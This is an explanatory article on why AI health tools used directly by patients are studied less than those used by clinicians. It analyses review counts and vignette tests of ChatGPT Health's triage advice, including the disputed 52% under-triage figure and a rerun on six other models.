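# Why AI health tools used by patients are studied less than those used by clinicians

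## Tools for patients and tools for clinicians

Artificial intelligence (AI) in health care is software that finds patterns in medical data or answers questions in ordinary language. People use it to diagnose illness, choose treatments, run hospitals and look after their own health. Some tools are narrow, such as a program that looks for one disease in one type of image. Others are very general, such as ChatGPT and similar chatbots, which answer questions about health and many other subjects.

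AI health tools fall into two groups according to who gets the output. A *provider-side tool* is one that a clinician, hospital or clinic uses to diagnose, treat or run services. A *patient-facing tool* sends its output directly to a patient or a member of the public, who decides what to do with it. According to Angus, Khera and colleagues in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the 2025 report of a summit convened by the medical journal JAMA, three in ten adults worldwide have used a mobile health app. Many of these apps contain AI, but most AI tools in the medical literature are for clinicians. The reasons start with how the tools work and who else is present when someone acts on their output.

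### What clinicians and hospitals use

Clinicians have taken up AI most widely for reading medical images. At a breast-screening service in Aberdeen, Scotland, two people read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) as usual, while a commercial program called Mia also analyzed the images. The readers could not see Mia's results while they worked (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). If Mia flagged a woman for more tests and the readers had not, staff then saw its result, looked at her images again, and decided whether to call her back.

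Other tools monitor patients for signs of a dangerous condition. Sepsis is an out-of-control reaction to infection that can kill, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a sepsis alert called COMPOSER in two San Diego emergency departments. Every hour, the software uses each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, medications and other details from the electronic health record to estimate the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. If the risk score is above a set level, an alert appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart, along with the main reasons for the score. The hospital chose to alert nurses because they open charts more often than doctors do. The nurse can answer that no infection is suspected, that treatment or tests are already under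 way, or that they will notify the doctor immediately. Answering that no infection is suspected silences the alert for eight hours.

Treatment suggestions work differently, because the clinician has usually formed a plan before the software comments on it. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that runs on a large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes two versions of the tool. The early version gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. The later version shows a green light when no action is needed, a yellow light when it has advice, and a red light when the clinician must review the case before going on. Clinicians make all the decisions.

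Scheduling software does not diagnose patients. English hospitals have used a program that predicts which patients will miss an appointment, using anonymized data and outside information such as the weather and traffic. According to NHS England's *NHS AI expansion to help tackle missed appointments and improve waiting times* (2024), the program then offers evening and weekend slots to people who have trouble attending during the day, and makes back-up bookings so that clinic time is not wasted.

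### What patients use

*Artificial Intelligence–Based Consumer Health Informatics Application* (Asan, Choi and Wang, 2023) reviews tools that take personal information from a patient and give personalized information back. Under the definition it adopts, a health professional may help the patient benefit from the tool, but the patient can also benefit without one.

Patients use AI health tools mainly for self-monitoring, education, early detection and support. One phone app calculates how much insulin a person with diabetes should inject. A program for people with knee arthritis explains the condition, asks what matters to them and estimates how they would fare. An app checks heartbeat recordings from a chest belt for irregular rhythms, and some smartwatches do a similar job from the wrist. Another app helps people with borderline personality disorder get through a crisis on their own.

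General chatbots are used for all of these purposes. *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* (Sim, 2026) reports that people ask them about symptoms, test results and treatment options outside the doctor's office. These chatbots are also *consumer tools*, meaning patient-facing tools that people get for themselves without a clinic or hospital. The insulin app is patient-facing too, but it was not a consumer tool because clinicians monitored the patients who used it.

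### Where the JAMA Summit's four categories fit

Angus and colleagues sort AI tools by purpose, which gives four categories.

| Category | Who uses it and why | Examples | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | A clinician, to support decisions on diagnosis or treatment | Sepsis alerts; heart ultrasound with automated diagnosis; eye-screening software | Provider-side |
| Direct to consumer | A person with a health or wellness concern, with or without a professional | Skin-diagnosis app; mental health chatbot; smartwatch that detects falls | Patient-facing |
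| Business operations | A health system or professional, to run services | Billing software; supply management; staff and patient schedules | Provider-side |
| Hybrid | Various users, for clinical and business purposes together | AI scribes; automated replies to patients' messages; online navigators | Some on each side |

Tools in the hybrid category are hard to classify. An AI scribe is a provider-side tool because it listens to a consultation and writes the notes and the bill, sometimes with possible diagnoses for the clinician to verify. An online navigator, which asks patients about their concerns and helps them book the right appointment, is patient-facing even though a hospital pays for it. Automated replies to patients' messages could be either, depending on whether the output goes first to a clinician, who reads and corrects each draft before sending it, or straight to the patient.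 The patient-facing side is therefore somewhat wider than "direct to consumer", because it includes tools that hospitals offer to their own patients.

Angus and colleagues define clinical tools as ones that a clinician uses to support decisions, but their first example is software for autonomous eye screening, which needs no clinician to interpret the image.

### Who reads the output and who checks it

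That example raises two easily confused questions: who reads the output, and whether a professional checks it before anyone acts. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) contrasts clinician-facing tools with patient-facing ones, which operate without professional oversight at the moment of decision. This fairly describes most tools, but there are exceptions on both sides.

| | A professional checks before anyone acts | No professional checks before anyone acts |
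|---|---|---|
| **Clinician or clinic reads the output** | Mammogram reader whose suggestions go to human readers | Autonomous eye-screening device in a clinic |
| **Patient reads the output** | Hospital chatbot with a doctor watching each conversation | General chatbot at home |

The eye-screening device IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina from people with diabetes, which can damage the retina and cause blindness. According to Drug Discovery and Development, the result is either referral to an eye care professional or another screening in 12 months. Clinics with no eye expertise can use the device. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* presents the result as a diagnosis without human oversight, whereas *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes the device as screening that selects patients for a specialist, who makes the final diagnosis. The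 first description fits patients who test negative, and the second fits those who test positive. After a positive result, an eye specialist examines the patient and can identify a false alarm. After a negative result, the patient may not be checked again for a year, so a missed case can go undetected for that time.

Patients can also use a chatbot directly while a doctor supervises. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called AMIE with patients of a Boston clinic, who typed their symptoms into it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked questions and then offered possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. A doctor followed each chat through screen sharing, out of the patient's sight, with instructions to step in if there was a risk of harm to the patient or others, if the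 chat caused serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the doctor talked to the patient and corrected any errors, and the clinician due to see the patient received the transcript.

AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from Google, without extra training on medical data, though Google's researchers did write detailed instructions for it. Much the same software could therefore fit in either cell of the bottom row. A supervised hospital chatbot and an unsupervised one at home differ mostly in their setting and supervision, and readers need to account for those differences before treating a study of one as evidence about the other.

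How much a doctor checks the software's output also varies. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US doctors use to bill for their services, and its *CPT Appendix S* divides the software used in those services into three classes. Assistive software supplies relevant data and leaves the conclusions to a doctor. Augmentative software produces something new, such as a risk score, that contributes to the doctor's decision. Autonomous software reaches its own conclusion, and it has three levels. At level I, a doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation. At level II, the software acts after giving the doctor time to stop it. At level III, it acts and continues unless the doctor intervenes. Even level III assumes that a doctor or other qualified professional monitors the results, so the scheme doesn't cover a chatbot that someone uses on their phone at home.

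### One patient, two routes

A hypothetical man of 58 wakes with a tight feeling across his chest, which might be a strained muscle, heartburn or a heart attack. His case leaves out some of what a real clinic would do, but we can use it to count the places where someone could catch a mistake.

Suppose first that he rings a clinic whose clinicians use software like AI Consult.

1. The person who answers asks how long he has felt this way and whether he is short of breath. This is *triage*, deciding how urgently someone needs care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. If he plays down his symptoms, a good question can bring them out.
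2. A clinician examines him, and can notice things that he never mentioned, such as his color, his blood pressure or an old heart problem in his record.
3. The clinician enters a plan: strained muscle, painkillers. The software compares the plan with the notes and shows red, which forces a second look. At this point the software can catch the clinician's mistake.
4. The software may be the one that is wrong, in which case the clinician can overrule it. This check is weaker than it sounds because of *automation bias*, the tendency to favor a computer's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. A wrong green light is worse still, because it gives the clinician no reason to stop and think.
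5. A nurse who runs a heart tracing, a laboratory result or a follow-up visit can still show that the plan was mistaken.

Now suppose that he picks up his phone and asks a general chatbot.

1. He types that his chest feels tight after a day of gardening. He does not mention that his arm aches or that he takes blood pressure tablets, because he sees no connection. Benton (2026), in *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, reports a warning about exactly this from Jordan Dale, the chief health AI officer of a Texas hospital: answers go wrong when patients leave out context. The chatbot may ask a follow-up question that fills the gap. If it does not, nothing else will, since it cannot see him.
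2. The chatbot answers. Its developer may have trained it to treat any chest symptom as a possible emergency, which would make up for his missing details. If it advises rest instead, that is *under-triage*: advice to seek less urgent care than the case needs.
3. He reads the answer. He can reject it, but to do so he would need some of the knowledge that he was asking for.
4. He goes back to bed. His wife may object, or the pain may get worse and change his mind.
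5. He sees a doctor days later and brings the chat with him, as Dale wants patients to do. The doctor can put him right, but by then he has already waited.

In the clinic, almost every check depends on a different person or system, whereas at home most depend on the patient, and the only professional check comes last. Handler raises the related concern that the handover from a patient-facing tool to human care can be slow or unclear.

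The Boston arrangement would have restored several checks, though the patient might never have reached the chatbot, because clinic staff had ruled out anyone who needed emergency care. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) proposes a cheaper arrangement, in which a doctor reviews the software's assessment after the conversation and remains accountable for the decision. That would catch a wrong diagnosis before anyone acted on it, but it would do less for a man having a heart attack while he typed, unless the doctor reviewed his case within minutes.

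### How researchers would study his case

The simplest way to test the home chatbot is with a *vignette*, a short written patient case with an agreed right answer. A researcher writes up the man's symptoms, asks doctors to agree on what he should do, gives the text to the chatbot and compares its answer with theirs. The test is quick, and anyone can repeat it with the next model. But the written case probably includes the aching arm, which the man didn't mention to the chatbot.

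A *randomized trial* assigns real people by chance either to the tool or to something else, called the *comparator*. This should make the groups alike in age, illness and everything else at the start, so researchers can attribute any later difference between them to the tool. Without the chatbot, this man might have used a search engine, phoned a nurse, asked his wife or done nothing. The choice of comparator matters a great deal here because a chatbot could easily do better than nothing but worse than the nurse.

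Researchers also have to decide what to measure. A *health outcome* is a change in a person's health, such as death, a missed diagnosis or relief from a symptom. Accuracy, satisfaction and frequency of use are easier to record, but they can be high even when a patient's health doesn't improve. A chatbot could correctly tell a patient to call an ambulance, and the patient could rate it highly but never make the call.

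## What reviews of the research literature show about the gap

People who call patient-facing tools "less studied" may mean that there are fewer papers about them, too few papers for the number of people who use them, or few papers that measure health outcomes. Reviews of the literature support the second claim most firmly. Papers about patient-facing tools are more common than the first claim suggests, and studies of health outcomes are scarce for clinicians' tools too.

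### How the JAMA Summit rated each category

Angus and colleagues judged how well researchers have evaluated each of their four categories of tool. They found many published evaluations of clinical tools, but scant data on the health effects of direct-to-consumer tools and some concerns about their safety and effectiveness. Some of the consumer tools that researchers have tested helped, while others gave harmful advice, contradicted medical guidelines or offered too little support to people in a mental health crisis. Angus and colleagues call the tools tested so far "a tiny fraction of the market".

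They add that bad results do not seem to have slowed the market's growth. This is limited evidence that people ignore those results, because the market can keep growing while the apps that failed a test lose users. To find out whether people act on the evidence, someone would have to track one app's sales before and after a critical study.

Providers use business operations tools, yet Angus and colleagues found very limited evaluation of the tools' effects on health. For example, software that schedules operating rooms could speed up or delay urgent surgery, but a hospital can adopt it without evaluating it. Insurers' software may also affect health. US insurers often require *prior authorization*, which means they must approve a treatment before paying for it. Many US doctors believe that insurers' use of AI to refuse these requests does widespread harm to patients, but no study has examined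 whether the software changed the rate of refusals. Researchers have studied AI scribes more, but they have mostly measured satisfaction and changes in clinicians' work.

How much a tool is studied may therefore depend on how close it is to a clinician's decision. Angus and colleagues write that the pressure for published evaluation seems strongest for the tools nearest to clinicians. Symptom chatbots and billing programs have little in common, but neither kind of tool advises doctors about patients, and researchers have done little to study the health effects of either. This explanation fits the ratings better than a simple split between patients and providers, although the ratings are a panel's judgment and not a count.

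### How many papers are about patients

Studies of AI health tools used by patients are hard to count because reviewers usually sort studies by task, not by who uses the tool. The task closest to patient use is patient education.

*Large Language Models in Healthcare*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, summarizes the review behind the most quoted count, which covers 519 studies. The reviewers searched two databases for studies published between January 2022 and February 2024 that tested a large language model on a health care task. They labeled each study with one or more tasks, with help from GPT-4. Of the studies, 44.5% tested medical knowledge, such as answers to licensing exam questions. Diagnosis was next at 19.5%, then patient education at 17.7%, or about 92 studies, while 9.2% covered treatment recommendations. Only four studies dealt with taking clinical notes, and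 one with billing codes.

Other reviews give similar shares for patient education. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* covers studies in which people judged the model's output. In those studies, 19.6% of the tasks were patient education and 28.1% were support for clinicians' decisions. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* covers 157 studies of systems that look up documents before they answer. Of these, 17.2% dealt with educating patients or their caregivers, and 44.6% with clinicians' decisions.

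Research on patients is also growing quickly. *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) identified 96 studies of language models in communication between the public, patients and clinicians. It classed 38 of these as "dynamic interaction", where the model holds a conversation. None of the 38 appeared in 2023, six appeared in 2024, and 32 in 2025.

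Other papers examine patients' perceptions of AI. Researchers published nine of these in 2020 and 102 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The papers often reported that patients accept AI that assists a clinician but are warier of AI that decides alone. They also found that patients' trust depends largely on whether their own clinician endorses the tool. These findings help hospitals that want to introduce AI, but they do not show what happens to people who use a chatbot at home.

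*The use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* reviews 120 studies of how patients and citizens see the subject. Of these, 73 were surveys and 11 were observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning anyone to a tool. Only four studied the general population, although anyone with a phone can use a consumer tool.

The same Stanford report counts papers on prospective trials of AI for medical images, which test the software on patients as they come in rather than on old records. The number of these papers rose from 417 in 2024 to 536 in 2025, when there were about five of them for every paper on patients' perceptions. The report's section on patients has one part on search summaries and one on attitudes. Its introduction mentions the evidence for patient-facing tools, but neither part counts studies of how those tools affect health.

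### Papers that grade the chatbot's answers

Many papers test chatbots on patients' questions. Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, found 137 studies of chatbots that summarize evidence or give health advice, even though their search ended in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. In two-thirds of the studies, researchers asked the chatbots for advice about treatment.

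A typical study of this kind puts a list of questions to a chatbot, and experts score the replies. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, researchers put standard questions about kidney disease in people with diabetes to six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. They assessed the replies mainly for safety, and also for accuracy, empathy and readability. They recruited no patients and said they did not intend to draw conclusions about anyone's health.

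Grading replies takes few resources and can expose a dangerous answer before a patient reads it, but a good grade does not show that a patient would understand the answer, believe it or act on it. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* makes this distinction for X-ray and scan reports that language models have rewritten in plain words. The studies mostly show that the new text is easier to read, but have not established that patients understand it better. Evidence on patients who use the models without supervision "remains absent", according to the review.

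Huo and colleagues also found that researchers judged the chatbot against a subjective standard in 64.5% of the studies. Another panel might therefore have scored the same reply differently. Researchers took the questions from expert opinion in 31% of studies, from the websites of professional societies in 20% and from clinical guidelines in 18%. An expert is likely to ask a clearer question than a worried person would. Fewer than a third of the studies discussed ethics, regulation and patient safety.

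Researchers' choice of subjects is a further problem. Of the 137 studies, 55 were about surgery and only 13 dealt with primary care, where most people first take a new symptom. Someone with an unexplained pain may have nobody to ask about it, while a patient preparing for an operation already has a surgeon.

*Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* scored chatbots' answers to questions about blood vessel disease and surgery. It concluded that future studies should also examine whether patients understand the information, and whether it changes when they seek care or which medicines they take.

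### How much study there is for the amount of use

A fair comparison of research with use would require the number of people who use each tool and the number of studies on it. Nobody has those figures for most tools, but a rough calculation can indicate the size of the gap.

Angus and colleagues put the number of mobile health apps at more than 350,000. Stanford HAI counts 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by December 2025, most of them for radiology. If only one health app in ten contained AI, there would still be 35,000 such apps, about 26 for every authorized device. Researchers would then need to publish 26 times as many studies of apps as of devices to study each product equally. That seems unlikely to have happened, since patient education accounts for less than a fifth of the language-model studies.

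The calculation has weaknesses. The FDA's list leaves out many hospital tools, including some alerts built into electronic health records, and includes a few consumer products. Many of the apps may also have hardly any users. If most people use only a handful of apps, researchers could cover most use by testing those.

A few products account for most of the research on general chatbots. ChatGPT was a subject of 135 of the 137 studies that Huo and colleagues reviewed. Only one of the 137 studies fully described the version of the model it tested, and 36 gave none of the model's characteristics. Without the version, nobody can repeat the test or tell whether the result applies to the model that people use now.

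Patients' use of AI health tools can run far ahead of research on them, as it has with the AI-written summaries in search engines. Stanford HAI reports that Google places such a summary above the results for 92% of searches about symptoms and for at least 84% of the other types of health search that it lists. People see these summaries without choosing to use an AI tool. The report includes no study of what people did after reading one.

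### How many studies measure health

Studies of language models rarely involve real patients, whether the tool is for patients or clinicians. In the review of 519 studies, only 5% used data from real patient care, while 95.4% used accuracy as a main measure. The 5% figure has since been widely repeated. Stanford HAI attributes it to the *State of Clinical AI* report, published in January 2026 by ARISE, a Stanford and Harvard research network. But Handler's account of that report traces the figure to the earlier review, so the report and the review are not independent evidence for it.

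A later and larger review by Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) found that a higher share of studies, 23%, used real patient data. The review used language models to help find and sort 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,048 used real patient data, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* found a similar share, 24%, among 187 studies about eye care, and a further quarter of those studies gave too little detail to tell whether they used real patient data.

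Researchers may now be using real data more often, or the reviewers may have defined it differently. Either way, the higher figure is of limited help to patients who use chatbots at home. Real patient data usually means hospital or clinic records, which are created when a professional sees the patient, and a conversation on someone's phone leaves no such record.

Randomized trials are much rarer. Chen and colleagues found 19 among their 4,609 studies, or about one in 240. Those 19 include trials of tools for clinicians, so fewer than 19 tested tools for patients. Chang and colleagues found five randomized trials, again of tools for both groups, among their 96 studies of communication.

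Research on AI tools for clinicians began before ChatGPT and so has a longer record. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) covers 86 randomized trials published between 2018 and November 2023. Of these, 58 compared clinicians who had AI with clinicians who did not. The main result was favorable in 70 of the 86 trials.

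Those trials give less evidence about health than their number suggests. In 46 of the 86, the main result was about diagnosis, such as how many abnormalities the clinician detected. Only 15 had a main result about patients' behavior or symptoms. Stomach and bowel medicine accounted for 37 trials, and in all of these the software analyzed video to assist the clinician. Finding more growths in the bowel is a step towards preventing cancer, but a trial that measures only detection cannot show how many cancers the software prevented. Four research groups ran 24 of those 37 trials, and 54 of the 86 took place at a single center. Han and colleagues also think it likely that some trials with disappointing results were never published.

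Two other counts also show that outcome data are scarce for tools used by clinicians. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* summarizes an earlier review, by Lam and colleagues, of 39 randomized trials of digital tools with AI. Only a third of the trials reported whether patients responded to treatment. Stanford HAI cites an analysis of 1,016 FDA authorizations, which found that only 2.4% of the devices with clinical studies had randomized trial data.

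The evidence on tools for patients is even thinner. Mental health is a useful example because so much of the care consists of talking. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of general-purpose models. Of these, 37 used vignettes or simulations and 22 ran the model on existing data. Only seven were prospective, meaning they collected new data as people used the model. Screening and diagnosis was the most common topic, with 29 studies. Four studies were about educating patients and three about engaging them in their care.

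The ARISE report reaches a similar conclusion about patient-facing tools in general. As Handler describes it, researchers seldom check whether people who use these tools have fewer missed diagnoses, better long-term health or easier access to the right care. The report warns that commercial pressure may lead companies to rely on simulations, short-term measures or engagement, which is how much people use a product. Engagement is an especially poor measure for a symptom chatbot, because a person who asks it the same question every night for a month may be getting worse.

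Data on outcomes are scarce for both patients' and clinicians' tools, but the clinicians' tools have been tested in dozens of randomized trials with real patients. The exact size of the gap is unknown because the reviews that count trials seldom record who the tool was for.

### What the counts leave out

Each review has rules about which studies to include, and some of those rules remove consumer tools before the counting starts.

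| Review | Period covered | Studies | What the rules leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of 519 language-model studies | January 2022 to February 2024 | 519 | Software that is not a language model, such as most wearables; tasks that combine text with images |
| Han and colleagues | 2018 to November 2023 | 86 | Any tool that does not feed into care by a clinical team |
| Huo and colleagues | Up to October 2023 | 137 | Tools other than chatbots |
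| Leung and colleagues | November 2022 to March 2026 | 66 | Self-help outside clinical care; chatbots built specially for mental health |
| Chang and colleagues | 2018 to November 2025 | 96 | Tests of a model's answers to set questions; papers without peer review |

The rule that Han and colleagues used makes sense for a review of clinical practice, but it would have excluded a trial of an app that people downloaded for themselves. Their count of 86 trials therefore doesn't show how many trials of consumer tools exist. Leung and colleagues chose general-purpose models partly because patients and clinicians are likely to use them informally. Yet they left out people who use them for self-help with no clinic involved, which is probably how most patients use them. The three studies on patient engagement are therefore not the total for mental health chatbots.

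Chang and colleagues excluded papers that only test a model's answers to set questions. Most of the papers Huo and colleagues counted were of this kind. Two reviews of chatbots can therefore have very different totals without either being wrong.

Labels can also make it unclear whether patients or clinicians use a tool. "Patient education" can cover both a chatbot for patients and a program that drafts leaflets for a nurse to correct. *Large language models in medicine* sorts registered trials into patient care, help with decisions and diagnosis, and data handling. The patient care group includes a planned Chinese trial that compares ChatGPT with ordinary online consultations for 1,000 people with high blood pressure. It also includes a simulated patient that teaches students to ask better clinical questions, though patients won't use it.

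These counts mostly leave out companies' own tests. Angus and colleagues expect developers of tools that need no FDA clearance to test whatever they claim the tools do. For a consumer app, that might be subscriber retention, which is useful to the company but reveals little about health. Some companies may have run good safety studies and kept them private. If so, the gap is narrower than the counts suggest, although patients and doctors can't use unpublished studies to choose a tool.

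The reviews are also limited by the age of the studies they cover. Huo and colleagues stopped searching in 2023, and models have changed a great deal since. Leung and colleagues searched until March 2026, but only three older models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had enough comparable studies for them to combine results on screening and diagnosis.

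## Tests of chatbots on written cases

Few trials follow people who use patient-facing tools, so the best-known evidence on whether chatbots give safe advice comes from vignettes, or written cases. How to interpret a result depends heavily on choices the researchers make before testing begins.

### How a vignette test works

1. Someone writes the case. One vignette describes a man of 23 with type 1 diabetes who has been very thirsty and slightly sick since the morning. He has diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic and which can kill. The writer decides which facts the chatbot gets, in what order and in whose words. Doctors wrote this case, but other researchers have used hospital records or asked a language model to write the cases.
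2. Someone sets the right answer, usually by choosing from a short scale. A common one has four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Doctors often disagree about the middle levels, so some researchers accept either of two neighboring answers.
3. The researcher gives the case to the chatbot in a new conversation, so that earlier cases cannot affect the reply. The message often includes instructions, such as to answer with one letter.
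4. The researcher scores the reply. A letter is easy to compare with the right answer. If the chatbot answers in prose, a person or another language model must first decide which level the advice amounts to, and a reply such as "get seen today, but go to emergency if your ketones are high" does not fit neatly into any of them.
5. The researcher repeats the test, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same message. Some also change a detail that should not matter, such as the patient's race, to see if the advice changes.

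In the 2010s researchers used this method on symptom checkers, websites and apps that ask a series of questions and suggest what to do. In the best-known audit, Semigran and colleagues (2015) tested 23 symptom checkers on 45 vignettes. The symptom checkers gave the right advice on urgency 57% of the time and tended to err on the side of caution.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began the test described in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions, for a total of 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood test results and oxygen levels.

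They then ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which gave 960 replies. The variants switched four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, a remark from a friend or relative that the problem was nothing serious (or was alarming), and an obstacle to care such as poor insurance. Working separately, three of the authors, all doctors, had used clinical guidelines to set the right answers, and they agreed closely. They accepted only one level of urgency for half of the vignettes and two for the other half.

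Among the vignettes with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health did best on those of moderate urgency. It gave the right level of urgency in 93% of replies when the patient needed a doctor within weeks, and in 77% when the patient needed one within 24 to 48 hours. When the patient could safely stay at home, it was right in only 35%. Most of these errors sent people to a doctor unnecessarily, but none sent them to an emergency department. When the patient needed emergency care, 52% of replies advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead.

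In the asthma case, some replies that gave the wrong advice mentioned that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, an early sign that breathing is failing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

The remarks from friends and relatives affected only the vignettes with two acceptable answers. The advice changed in 13% of replies with a remark and 3% without one, and about half of all the changes were towards less urgent care. Race and sex had no clear effect, but the test was too small to rule out a difference that would matter to patients.

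Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested the banner with a US crisis line number that ChatGPT Health shows to people who may be at risk of suicide. They wrote two versions of seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, making 14 vignettes, and tested each in 16 variants. The banner appeared for only four vignettes, and the counts in the supplement add up to 41 of 224 replies. Thinking about a method usually means that a person is in more danger, yet only one of the six vignettes about patients who had thought about one ever produced the banner. In that scenario, it appeared in all 16 replies when the patient described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when the message also listed normal blood test results. The replies still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Normal blood tests don't indicate whether someone is at risk of suicide, and scoring is unlikely to explain the result because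 it only required recording whether the banner appeared.

### Where the 52% comes from

Emergency care was the only right answer for just four of the 60 vignettes. Those four described an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, each with and without measurements. Each was tested in 16 variants, and 33 of the 64 replies (51.6%) recommended care that was not urgent enough.

The asthma case accounts for 28 of the 33 replies that under-triaged the emergency. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 15 of 16 replies when given only symptoms and in 13 of 16 when also given measurements. It under-triaged ketoacidosis in five of 32 replies, all when given measurements. The headline result therefore depends mostly on one asthma case, which the researchers ran 32 times. Repeating the case shows that the advice was not due to chance, but it adds little about other emergencies.

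One of the journal's reviewers made much the same point before publication, according to the peer review file. Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed that the sample was small, but answered that the failures were unambiguous and could harm patients. They also added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health told the patient to go to the emergency department in all 128 replies to these cases.

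With those included, the under-triage rate would be 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% is an estimate of the rate in real emergencies, because the researchers chose the mix of cases. The real rate would depend on how many of the people who ask a chatbot have a slowly worsening asthma attack and how many have something more obvious, and on how many people in an emergency ask a chatbot at all when they could call an ambulance.

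### The rerun on six other models

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, object to how the questions were asked. Unlike most people's messages to a chatbot, the message told ChatGPT Health to use only the information given, choose one letter from A to D, state its confidence as a percentage, and choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

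To see how much this mattered, the researchers took the reference variant of each of the 60 vignettes, which has no remark from a friend and no obstacle to care, and gave it to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, twice each. The first condition used the original message word for word. The second used a message rewritten as a patient might put it, with every fact kept, and let the model answer in prose. The third used the same rewritten message but asked for a single letter. A doctor checked all the rewritten messages, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or the urgency. Two language models scored the prose answers. The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in Australia, where they work.

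The table shows how many replies sent the patient to the emergency department in the four cases behind the headline.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original message | Six models, original message | Six models, patient's words, prose answer | Six models, patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
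| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| **Under-triage rate** | **52%** | **17%** | **50%** | **21%** |

Where a cell has two numbers, the two scoring models gave different results. The 50% is 48 of 96 verdicts, because both models scored each of the 48 replies.

Given the same facts, the same six models appear to miss 17% or 50% of emergencies, depending on the format. All 48 verdicts behind the 50% were "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours", but the replies mostly told patients to be seen the same day. For the young man with diabetes and no measurements, they said to check his glucose and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if the results were high or he could not check. The scale has no level for same-day care, and the researchers had told the scoring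 models to ignore conditional advice, so such replies counted as under-triage. When the same models had to answer the same message with one letter, they chose the emergency department every time.

This makes it hard to defend 52% as the rate at which chatbots in general miss emergencies, but it casts less doubt on the result for ChatGPT Health. The six models got the same exam-style message as ChatGPT Health, so the format can't explain the difference by itself. They sent the asthma patient with measurements to the emergency department in 12 of 12 replies, while ChatGPT Health did so in three of 16. ChatGPT Health ran on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, and OpenAI's settings for the product may also have contributed.

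The six models were tested on only one of the 16 variants, which might explain some of the difference. Fraile Navarro and colleagues separately ran all 16 variants of each of the two symptoms-only vignettes through two models. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in all eight ketoacidosis variants without a friend's remark, but in only one of the eight that included a remark.

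Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest comparing their 17% with ChatGPT Health's answers to the four reference variants alone, where it under-triaged one of four, or 25%. That figure depends heavily on the choice of variant. ChatGPT Health got only one of the 16 variants of the symptoms-only asthma case right, and that one happens to be the reference variant. Almost any other choice would have made the figure at least two of four.

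The models did badly on the symptoms-only asthma case in every format. Either they all underestimate a dangerous attack, or the answer counted as correct is too strict. The doctor who checked a sample of the replies thought it was too strict and that a visit within 24 to 48 hours was appropriate. Three doctors who worked from guidelines had judged otherwise, so the question remains open. If either answer were acceptable for asthma, ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate would fall to five of 32, or 16%, all from ketoacidosis. Those errors would still be serious, because the replies recognized the condition and then advised waiting. The rerun could not test the suicide banner, a feature of OpenAI's product that the six models lack when researchers use them directly.

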